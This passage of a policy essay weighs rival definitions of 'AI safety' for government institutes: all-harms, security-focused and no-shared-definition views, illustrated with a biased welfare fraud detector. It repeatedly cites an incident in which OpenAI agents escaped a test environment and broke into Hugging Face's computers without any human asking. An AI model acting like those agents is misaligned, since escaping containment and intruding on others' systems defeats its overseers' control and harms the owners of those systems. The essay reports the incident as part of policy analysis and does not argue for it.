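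The committee recommended that the US AI Safety Institute develop evaluation standards for all of this. It explicitly included harm from "relatively low-capability automated decision systems", which would have included the fraud detector. It also asked for substantial research funding through the institute and other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

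NAIAC warned against overemphasising any one kind of risk, but it didn't say which standards the institute should write first or what it should drop if money ran short. Breadth may have been the easiest position for such a mixed committee to agree on, because ranking the harms would have meant telling some members that their concern came last. The institute had only months to act on the advice before a new administration took over and changed its mandate.

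### Safety for whom?

Davies and Birtwistle made a similar case for the Ada Lovelace Institute before the Bletchley summit. They warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice put every existing AI system beyond the reach of international governance. Since the escapes of 2026, frontier models are a poor example of systems that such a definition would exclude, but the warning still applies to the fraud detector, which a summit on extreme risks would ignore however many families it harmed.

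They also drew an analogy with medicines, air travel and food, where the idea of safety helps to maintain public trust and protect things people value. One of their examples was whether food will stay affordable. That example weakens the case, because a high price doesn't make food unsafe, and nobody expects food inspectors to control prices. A broad definition of safety can easily grow into a list of everything people want from a technology.

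Davies and Birtwistle's best point is about who ranks the harms. They ask "safety for whom, and from what?" and observe that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly harm women, while bad working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income workers in the Global South. Someone exposed to neither may rank both low without noticing. Davies and Birtwistle therefore want consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of marginalised people to help set or scrutinise policy. This would partly address the problem of comparing unlike harms, because the people affected would have a say in how much each one counts, but a director would still have to decide what to do when those groups disagree.

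Davies and Birtwistle argued that attention to one kind of harm need not come at the expense of another, because tests before release, clearer accountability and public involvement should help with many risks at once. This is a good argument about legislation, since one law can require companies to test for both bias and dangerous capabilities. It is less convincing about an institute's staff, because auditing for bias and testing for escape are different jobs and the institute has to pay for both.

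### Harm outside the laboratory

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was one of the experts on the March 2024 panels. A week later, in *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that people usually can't say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse legitimate ones too. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary biology. For disinformation, a user can ask a model to summarise true news stories and add the misleading context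 later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false material did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where email scanners and lists of dangerous websites already are. They make exceptions for a few outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but objects to blanket statements, and holds that some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless, so the two sides differ mainly over how often the model is the right place to start.

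The argument matters more for an institute's tasks than for its scope. An institute could include bias in its definition of safety and still miss the harm from the fraud detector if it tested models only in a laboratory. How much a false flag hurts a family depends on what the welfare office does with it. The family may be unable to pay the rent if the flag stops their payment at once, but may lose only ten minutes if it just prompts a caseworker to telephone. Someone who holds the catastrophic view could also accept this argument and work on controlling access to laboratories and dangerous materials.

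Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face less well, because it is mainly about users who hide a harmful purpose behind an innocent request. Nobody had asked those agents for the attack, either openly or in disguise.

### Does a term that covers everything guide anything?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the obvious objection to the all-harms view, that a term covering everything gives no guidance, by arguing that their definition leaves out a good deal. It excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, because they aren't naturally questions about reducing harm. It also excludes research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation, because that research aims at a benefit.

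They also exclude work whose main aim is justice for people whom a system has already harmed, although one project can belong to several fields. The definition therefore has limits, but this one is awkward. A family wrongly accused of benefit fraud may want, above all, an explanation and a chance to appeal. Research on how to provide these would not count as AI safety unless it also aimed to prevent future harm. An institute that followed the definition could correct the fraud detector without helping the people it had already flagged.

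Fearnley and Habli see a broad definition of safety as useful because it makes people say which harm they mean. Their example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry developed the idea more than 60 years ago. When safety meant protection from physical harm, engineers didn't have to specify the kind of harm. A developer writing a safety case for AI now has to name the harm, explain why it matters and say for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But developers only have to do this if somebody demands a safety case. An institute whose founders tell it only to work on "AI safety" can leave the harm unspecified.

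The best reply is that scope and priority are separate. A health ministry's title covers every illness, but the ministry relies on laws, budgets and targets to decide whether to buy a scanner or hire nurses. A broad scope changes the reasons an official has to give. If claimants ask a catastrophe institute to examine the fraud detector, its director can say that bias isn't AI safety. The director of an all-harms institute has to explain why other work comes first, and the claimants can challenge that explanation.

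That helps them only if she has an order of priorities to defend. Kasirzadeh suggests one in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, writing that a credible agenda must keep unlikely catastrophes in view while giving priority to risks people can already measure and reduce. A director could apply that rule immediately, and the fraud detector would rank high because the welfare office's own records show how often it is wrong. Someone who fears extinction would object that the worst outcomes are the hardest to measure, so they would always have to wait. That critic and the director could accept the same definition of AI safety and still disagree about the budget.

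## The view that public bodies should work on security instead

A government can avoid arguing over what "AI safety" covers by no longer using the term. In February 2025 the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kyle made the fullest official case for the security view in his speech *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

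### Someone to defend against

In most of Kyle's examples, someone was deliberately doing harm. He described state-backed hackers who write malicious code with AI, and thieves who imitated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

A defence that works against accidents can fail against an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a standard example from cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If his number differs from hers, noise has corrupted the message. But the checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's changes, Alice needs to send a code calculated from both the message and a key that only she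 and Bob have.

A similar difference matters when testing AI models. If a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to one request in a million, few ordinary users will ever see them, but an attacker will search for that request and then repeat it. Kyle reported that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, a weakness that a test of ordinary use could easily have missed.

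In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the new name, Kyle also said that the main job of any government was to keep its citizens "safe and protected". Few people dispute that duty. It is a good reason to spend public money on defence against AI-assisted attacks, but a weaker reason to prefer the word "security", because the same duty would cover a power cut caused by a faulty model.

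Security work also brings useful partners. Kyle's institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, which presumably know more about weapons and hostile states than a civilian tester does. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce likewise told the American centre to coordinate with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. But neither country needed to rename its institute to work with these partners. The American institute set up a national security taskforce in November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, according to an announcement cited in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

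Kyle also gave a simpler reason in a video report by Brooksl, saying he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was already doing, such as checking whether new models could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start.

### Speech, bias and party support

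Kyle told his audience in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. This partly answers a problem with the all-harms view, that the head of a testing laboratory has no special authority to weigh one kind of harm against another. Kyle spared her some of those judgements, but she would still have to choose between work on fraud, child sexual abuse images and biological weapons, which are no easier to compare.

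In the United States, the word "safety" had become a liability because of its association with "woke AI". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Kraus thought the Trump administration might come to treat any discussion of AI risk with suspicion, even where only a small part of it was politically sensitive. An institute that works only on weapons and hacking gives such critics less to object to.

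There is some evidence that the approach works. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took the survival of the American institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. But he was writing for an advocacy group that welcomed the outcome. The institute's new name also contains neither "safety" nor "security", so at most the case suggests that dropping "safety" helped.

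"Security" can also attract the complaint it was supposed to avoid. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in his statement on the American centre that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) found his language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from these standards and to keep AI systems secure by national security standards. Kyle promised to protect Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which a later minister could easily read as a reason to police disinformation. The British institute stays out of arguments about speech because the government explicitly excluded them from its mandate, and the government could have done the same for a safety institute.

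Security language can also close off debate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of national survival, and regulation becomes very hard to defend. The paper mainly criticises the race with China rather than tests for dangerous capabilities. Still, a security institute might find it awkward to criticise a domestic company that ministers regard as a national asset.

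### When the attacker isn't a person

Lin and colleagues, three computer scientists at Ohio State University, wanted to settle the boundary between the two terms. They define both as properties of an AI system:

- AI safety is the property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about the system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use.
- AI security is the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so that its secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with it and it keeps working.

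On their account, a security problem involves something valuable, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use. They class both bias and the risk of human extinction as safety problems. A body that adopted their definitions and worked only on security would therefore have to stop working on both the biased fraud detector and the loss of human control. Kyle, however, dropped only bias. He warned in Munich that danger might come "from the models themselves" and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

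The definitions also don't clearly cover a novice who wants to make a pathogen and gets answers from a model with no safeguards. Lin and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse as a security problem, but their definition of security covers only attacks on the AI system itself, and the novice hasn't attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Their definition of safety may not cover the case either, because the novice intended the harm and the developer didn't, and they don't specify whose intention counts. Yet the British government named chemical and biological weapons first when it explained its institute's new name.

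Ministers and engineers use "security" differently. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and stolen data, and disagree only about what "safety" means. Ministers mainly meant protecting the country from people who use AI against it. They replaced "safety", whose meaning was disputed, with a word that already had a settled technical meaning different from the one they intended.

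The break-in at Hugging Face, which was an intrusion for that company and an accident for OpenAI, is even harder to classify. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people or groups, such as criminals, state-sponsored hackers and malicious insiders, but no human ordered this attack. Treating the agent itself as the adversary would require deciding whether a computer program can intend an attack. Hugging Face could shut the intruder out without deciding that, but a public body whose scope depends on intent would have to decide it before knowing whether the case was within its scope.

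*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes safety from security without referring to intent. It adopts the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby's idea that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. By this definition, the event involved both safety and security, because OpenAI's agents harmed their surroundings and Hugging Face's computers were harmed from outside. The distinction describes the event well, but it doesn't tell a government with a safety body and a security body which of them should investigate.

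People have begun to mix the vocabularies of safety and security. AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in 2026 said they would work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That pledge combines hacking, usually a security matter, with unintended behaviour, usually a safety one. That October, about 400 scientists called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of "security incidents", according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes limits on what agents may do and controls outside the model on autonomous systems. People who hold the catastrophic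 view have wanted such work for years and would call it safety.

### What a security body leaves out

The British renaming drew criticism the same day. The institute's work had included AI's wider effects on society. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from that work. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that decisions about the data used to train models would pass to the most powerful internet platforms.

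The Center for AI Policy worried more about accidents. It compared a body that studies only misuse to an aviation inspector who checks the pilot and ignores the aeroplane, and it warned of models malfunctioning in water systems, electricity grids or financial markets. Kyle had kept loss of control in scope, so the Center went too far in thinking that the British institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. But his account of the institute's work did not obviously cover accidents that involve neither an attacker nor a loss of control, such as a model miscalculating the dose of chlorine at a waterworks.

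Ten days after his speech, Kyle (2025) answered the point about bias in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported efforts to develop ways of reducing discrimination, and the department also worked on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that a system is trustworthy.

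Neither programme is a regulator, so neither could order the welfare office to correct its fraud detector. Albergotti's point about existing agencies is the better reply. In Britain, those agencies include regulators for data protection, equality, medical devices and transport. The reply works well for a self-driving car, because a transport regulator knows more about roads than an AI institute does. It works less well for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and water companies all use, because each regulator sees only the faults in its own industry.

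A security institute could partly fill this gap. If its testers were checking a model for weapons knowledge and noticed that it often got drug doses wrong, they could tell the medical regulator. But they would find such faults only by chance, and nobody would have the job of looking for them.

### One word for two ideas

Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, opens his paper with the British renaming because Chinese usually translates both "AI safety" and "AI security" as *réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*, which can't express the change. German has the same problem, since *KI-Sicherheit* could translate either term. In French, *sécurité* appears in the terms for both road safety and national security, but there is also *sûreté*, which usually means safety in a nuclear power station and security at an airport. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*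 (2026), the British institute, AISI, translated the name of its French counterpart as the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security", though "Evaluation and Safety" would have been just as possible.

Zhao argues that the overlap can cause engineering mistakes. The makers of a self-driving car might claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could then bypass the check on software updates and install one that changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. If the review documents describe everything as an *ānquán* problem, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards was complete, not how the car verifies its updates.

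He proposes that Chinese engineers keep *ānquán* for safety and use *ānbǎo*, a word associated with guarding people and property, for security. He accepts that laws and standards have fixed the old usage, and calls this the strongest objection. He would therefore leave official names alone and start with new papers and textbooks. Another objection is that *ānbǎo* doesn't sound like a computing term, and he replies that "firewall" and "cloud" once didn't either.

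Governments may also, for political reasons, mean different things by the same word. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts on AI published by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which words appeared near each other more often than chance would predict. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. The word most closely associated with *ānquán* in the Chinese texts was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but use it to govern different things.

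Part of that contrast may come from translation. Guo and Zhang compared the neighbours of "safety" in English with those of *ānquán* in Chinese, which means both "safety" and "security". *Ānquán* would probably have had more political neighbours even if the policies had been identical. A fairer comparison would combine "safety" and "security" in the English texts.

The ambiguity still matters for joint statements. Suppose Britain and China promised to tell each other about "AI safety incidents". A British official might report an agent that escaped from its test environment but not hackers stealing a model. A Chinese official, reading *ānquán*, could report both, and perhaps a chatbot's answer that the government considered a threat to social stability. Both countries could keep the promise in good faith and exchange very different reports.

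Vague wording also makes a statement easier to sign, so diplomats may want to keep it. Guo and Zhang blame failures of coordination on the lack of a shared object, but they studied texts rather than negotiations and don't show that any particular agreement failed because of a word. Where precision matters, governments can describe the event instead of naming the category. For example, "An AI system entered a computer without its owner's permission" means much the same in all four languages.

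### The network that dropped "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. There they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator.

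The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities and that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. None of this explains what was wrong with "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as the latest of several, and Kraus had already noticed that the word did not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. The members didn't choose "security" instead, so the renaming supports the security view's case against "safety" but not its case for "security".

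Much of the work continued after the network changed its name. Under its old name, it had run joint tests in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and a third whose results it published in July 2025. The European Commission described the third as a test of AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) now presents that test under the network's new name.

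AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement on evaluation that the network's members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also test in different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere. At a meeting in Seoul in July, the network completed its first formal guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that test models. Its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

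The network's members didn't need to agree on why they were doing this. The US centre is housed in NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the centre's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Australia contributed to the July guidance through its AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Canada and Singapore have also kept "safety" in their institutes' names. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. She wants it to work with the UN's scientific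 panel on what to measure.

The members have not settled what to measure. In February, one of their open questions was whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations don't always measure risk, and may just compare models on a public set of questions. Somebody could have objected that such a comparison was outside the purpose of a network of safety institutes, but it plainly belongs in a network for measurement, where it can take staff away from tests for dangerous capabilities.

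## The view that no shared definition is needed

The members of the international network kept working together after they dropped "safety" from its name, although they wanted different things from the work. On the no-definition view, this is normal, because a public body needs staff, money and a list of tasks, and it can have all three while the people in it disagree about what AI safety is.

Contrary to the argument from the missing definition, people who hold the no-definition view think a mandate can be clear before anyone settles the disagreement. Most people in every camp would already tell an institute to test whether a model gives help with pathogens. They would disagree about the biased fraud detector, but a definition might not settle that, since the British institute's definition left its priorities open. Waiting for agreement would also delay the tests they agree on.

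### Disputes that don't end

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that people can dispute the proper use of some concepts forever without being confused or dishonest. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

He explained the idea with an imaginary sport that resembles skittles but has no points, judges or season. The champions are whichever team most supporters think plays the game best. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Every bowler needs some of both, so the teams are playing the same game. But their supporters rank the skills differently, and no rule can show whose ranking is right. Each group calls its own team "the champions" and tries to win over the rest.

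Gallie called a concept essentially contested if it meets five conditions:

- it gives credit for an achievement that people value;
- the achievement has several parts;
- people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders;
- what counts as the achievement may change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict;
- each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

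"AI safety" meets these criteria fairly easily. Calling a system safe praises it, and people rank protection from bias, accidents and extinction differently. What counts as achieving safety has also changed. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues illustrated accidents with a cleaning robot, and ten years later people were worrying about agents that break into other companies' computers.

Gallie saw that a muddled word could meet the same five conditions. People might be using it for two different things, and would stop arguing if they noticed. He therefore added two conditions that would justify keeping the word. First, all sides must trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept. Second, it must be plausible that competition between them sustains and develops what that example achieved better than anything else could.

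Gallie's requirement of a common origin is a problem for "AI safety". People who fear extinction look back to early writing about superintelligent machines, while safety engineers look back to aircraft and factories. If these origins have nothing in common, Yudkowsky is right that the problems should have different names. But Gallie allowed that the different uses of "democracy" might go back to several independent traditions, provided these were similar enough. All the camps in AI safety want to stop machines from harming people, which seems at least as much common ground as he found among the revolts and reforms behind "democracy".

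If the term does qualify, an institute has a reason to employ people from several camps. Gallie thought that people who recognised a dispute as endless would see lasting critical value in their opponents' views and argue better. An argument can also have force for people it doesn't convert. In his sports example, one brilliant performance may win over a wavering supporter of another team and make the loyal ones take notice. The break-in at Hugging Face might have a similar effect. An institute researcher who was already unsure might move to work on loss of control, and a colleague who still puts bias first might accept that this work deserves some money.

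Gallie warned that rival uses of a concept might frustrate the activity they were supposed to sustain, or that the competition might do too much harm. People who realise that they will never persuade their opponents may also resort to force. He declined to predict whether arguing over "democracy" would improve democracy or inflame conflicts. His examples also come from whole societies, where a church or an artistic movement can go its own way, whereas an institute's director has to submit a spending plan every year even if the staff still disagree about what safety means.

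### Different reasons for the same work

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how people at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, worked together between 1907 and 1939 without agreeing on why. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded and funded the museum. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how the environment affects evolution. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, the university wanted money and prestige, and the trappers wanted cash. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to persuade trappers not to kill animals by hitting them on the head, which broke the skulls.

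They still built an important research collection, and Star and Griesemer give two reasons. The first is that Grinnell set strict methods. A collector had to record in a standard notebook where and when he caught an animal, but he didn't have to know any evolutionary theory. This let people agree on how to do the work even if they might have disagreed about why they were doing it.

The second reason is what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which several groups use for different purposes but still recognise as the same thing. A boundary object has a loose meaning when the groups share it and a more exact one when a single group works with it. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum, and each has a possible equivalent in AI safety.

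| Type of boundary object | At the museum | Possible equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an ordered store from which each group takes what it needs | The collection of specimens | A database of AI incidents |
| Ideal type: a fairly vague description that is good enough for everyone | The idea of a species | The term "AI safety" |
| Coincident boundaries: one outline with different contents | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and ecological zones for biologists | A list of frontier models, with different tests for each group |
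| Standardised form: the same record from everyone | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | A common template for test results |

Suppose an institute gives an AI agent a hacking task in a closed test environment and records every command. A researcher who fears loss of control can search the record for attempts to escape the environment. A security official can look for skills that would help a criminal, and someone worried about everyday reliability can count how often the agent reported success after failing. They don't need to agree on what AI safety is, but they all need a complete record and a test that others can repeat. Agreement among the network's members goes about this far, since their shared guidance deals with how to test.

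The museum is a weaker precedent for an institute whose staff share only a word. Most of its participants wanted to preserve California's nature, and the museum paid those who didn't. Alexander could hire and fire its staff. Star and Griesemer also admit that they tell the managers' side of the story more fully than the collectors'. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, Star later complained that people who borrowed the idea had concentrated on flexible meaning and neglected the rest, including how the groups organise their work. Calling "AI safety" a boundary object because everyone reads it differently would repeat that mistake. An institute would also need an exact version of the term for each team and methods common to all teams.

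Lawyers work in a similar way. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people in a legal dispute agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, but not on the underlying principle. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he described a different kind of agreement, on abstract words such as "freedom of speech". He thought people need such words to make a constitution, but that life under an existing one depends on agreement about particular doctrines and practices.

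An institute's board could use Sunstein's method. If one member fears extinction, another fears any outbreak of disease and a third fears terrorists, all three could still vote to test whether a new model can help with pathogens before it is released. If they first had to write down the principle behind the vote, they might never vote.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They urged scholars working on near-term problems and those working on long-term ones to support the same policies wherever their aims overlapped, but only if the theoretical disagreement looked unlikely to end soon and the practical problem was urgent. One of their examples was limiting technology that lets authorities secretly shape what people do and value. Near-term scholars might object to surveillance today, while long-term scholars might fear that a future government could use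 such technology to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also suggested joint work on military AI, disinformation, and how researchers publish work that others could misuse.

Stix and Maas assumed that a united group has more influence on governments than a divided one. They cited the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to agreed, concrete aims and helped prepare the way for a treaty in 1972. A public quarrel among nanotechnology experts in 2003 may have reduced that field's political influence. Because these cases were hand-picked, they can't show how much difference unity made.

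Their proposal is also harder to apply inside a public body. A scholar who studies bias can support a treaty on military AI and give up almost nothing, but an institute has to fund all its work from one budget. If its board agrees only that pathogens and bias are both important, the director still doesn't know how to divide the money between them.

Stix and Maas acknowledged other limits. An agreement of this kind may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has examined how far it extends. It may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The participants may also agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. Stix and Maas called this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because the participants stop discussing their principles and still get no policy.

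### What governments signed at Bletchley

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, governments published a joint statement on AI safety. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that the signatories included the United States and China.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, does not define AI safety. Near the start, it uses "safe" broadly: the governments wanted AI to be safe in a way that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Two paragraphs later, they listed safety as a separate item alongside fairness, privacy and bias mitigation. People with either a broad or a narrow view of AI safety can therefore quote the document in support.

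The governments described the risks in equally broad terms. They recognised significant risks in "domains of daily life" such as housing and employment, and called issues such as bias and privacy "critically important". For frontier models, they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". A government that thought catastrophe very unlikely could sign, because "potential" implies no particular probability. Governments also did not have to choose between accidents and attacks, because the wording covered both.

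They also left open whether companies should face binding rules and who would decide whether a system was safe enough. Countries would act "as appropriate", and their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The United States and China could probably both sign without changing what they were already doing.

The Declaration does lean slightly towards the catastrophic view. The governments affirmed the urgency of dealing with everyday risks, but they called it "especially urgent" to understand frontier risks better, and their agenda was for frontier risks.

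In Sunstein's terms, this was an agreement on abstract words, and people soon interpreted it differently. The British hosts' *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called it a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), in the trade publication Silicon UK, said the countries had all agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The governments had mentioned catastrophic harm, but not harm to humanity as a whole.

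A more practical statement the next day had fewer names on it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not among the countries. It may have declined, or the hosts may not have asked, so its absence doesn't show that precise wording drives states away.

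The vague agreement did bring rival states together. The signatories also promised to support an international network for research on frontier AI safety. The network of institutes founded a year later had ten members, all signatories of the Declaration, but China did not join. Most joint testing so far has therefore happened in a smaller group whose members already cooperated on other things.

### How vague goals affect an agency

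Researchers in public administration have often claimed that government bodies have unusually vague goals and that the vagueness affects how they work. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, pointed out that few people had measured goal ambiguity or tested such claims on a large sample. They distinguished four kinds and devised a measure for each:

- **Mission comprehension ambiguity** is how hard the agency's mission is to understand. They applied a readability formula, which counts long words and long sentences, to its mission statement.
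- **Directive goal ambiguity** is the room for interpretation in turning goals into instructions. They compared the volume of rules the agency had written with the volume of law it administered.
- **Evaluative goal ambiguity** is the room for disagreement about whether the agency has succeeded. They calculated what share of its performance indicators were subjective, or counted work done instead of results.
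- **Priority goal ambiguity** is the room for disagreement about which goals come first. They counted its long-term goals and annual targets, and treated a longer list as more ambiguous.

None of them measures whether people dispute a word in the agency's title. The British institute's original mission, to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity, is short and easy to read, so it would probably score well on the readability formula. But it gives staff little idea of what to do. The institute would score worse on evaluation and priorities, which its founders left vague.

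Their next paper, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), found that agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to get lower performance ratings from employees.

Later work used the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire the White House budget office used to assess federal programmes. *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies* (Jung and Rainey, 2011) compared measures of goal ambiguity from these assessments with a separate survey of federal employees. Where goals were more ambiguous, employees were less likely to report that a sense of public duty motivated them to do a good job. Because the two measures came from different sources, disgruntled employees could not have produced the link by complaining about both the goals and their own motivation.

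*Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector* separates vague targets, vague deadlines and unclear priorities from a mission that employees don't understand. This distinction is easier to apply to a new institute, because a minister could deal with the first three problems in a letter without defining AI safety.

In *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, Jung (2014) observed that researchers generally assumed that ambiguous goals went with worse performance, but had rarely tested this for individual programmes. The budget office's assessments made such a test possible, but the assessors asked both whether a programme had clear targets and whether it had met them. A programme without targets can hardly show that it met them, so it might score badly while doing useful work.

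Vagueness can also help. *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviewed claims about both its good and bad effects. A vague goal can attract supporters who want different things, as it did at Bletchley, and leave room for unexpected events. If a government had told an institute only to test models just before their release, the institute would have had no authority to study the OpenAI agents, which escaped during one of the company's own tests.

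### Applying this to AI institutes

These studies show that ambiguous goals and poor results often occur together, but the ambiguity may not be the cause, because politics could produce both. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, studied whether the attention an agency gets from politicians affects how ambiguous its goals are. Pandey (2006) examined how the political environment relates to ambiguous goals and to employees' uncertainty about their roles. If politicians who fight over an agency leave its goals vague and also cut its budget, its performance may fall because of the cut, in which case clearer goals would not help much.

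The nature of the work could also explain part of the link. An office that pays pensions can count late payments, but a foreign ministry can't easily count the wars it prevented, so its goals will look vaguer however well its diplomats do their jobs. An institute that tries to prevent a catastrophe has much the same problem.

AI institutes also differ from the agencies in these studies. Most federal agencies have had years to turn their goals into routines, backed by laws and regular budgets. The institutes date from 2023 or later, and some have already changed their names and duties. The international network has ten members, too few for a similar statistical comparison. Nobody has tested whether defining a disputed word in a public body's title improves its work. The American findings suggest which parts of a mandate to check first, but they can't show how much an undefined title harms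 an AI institute.

### A vague title with precise tasks

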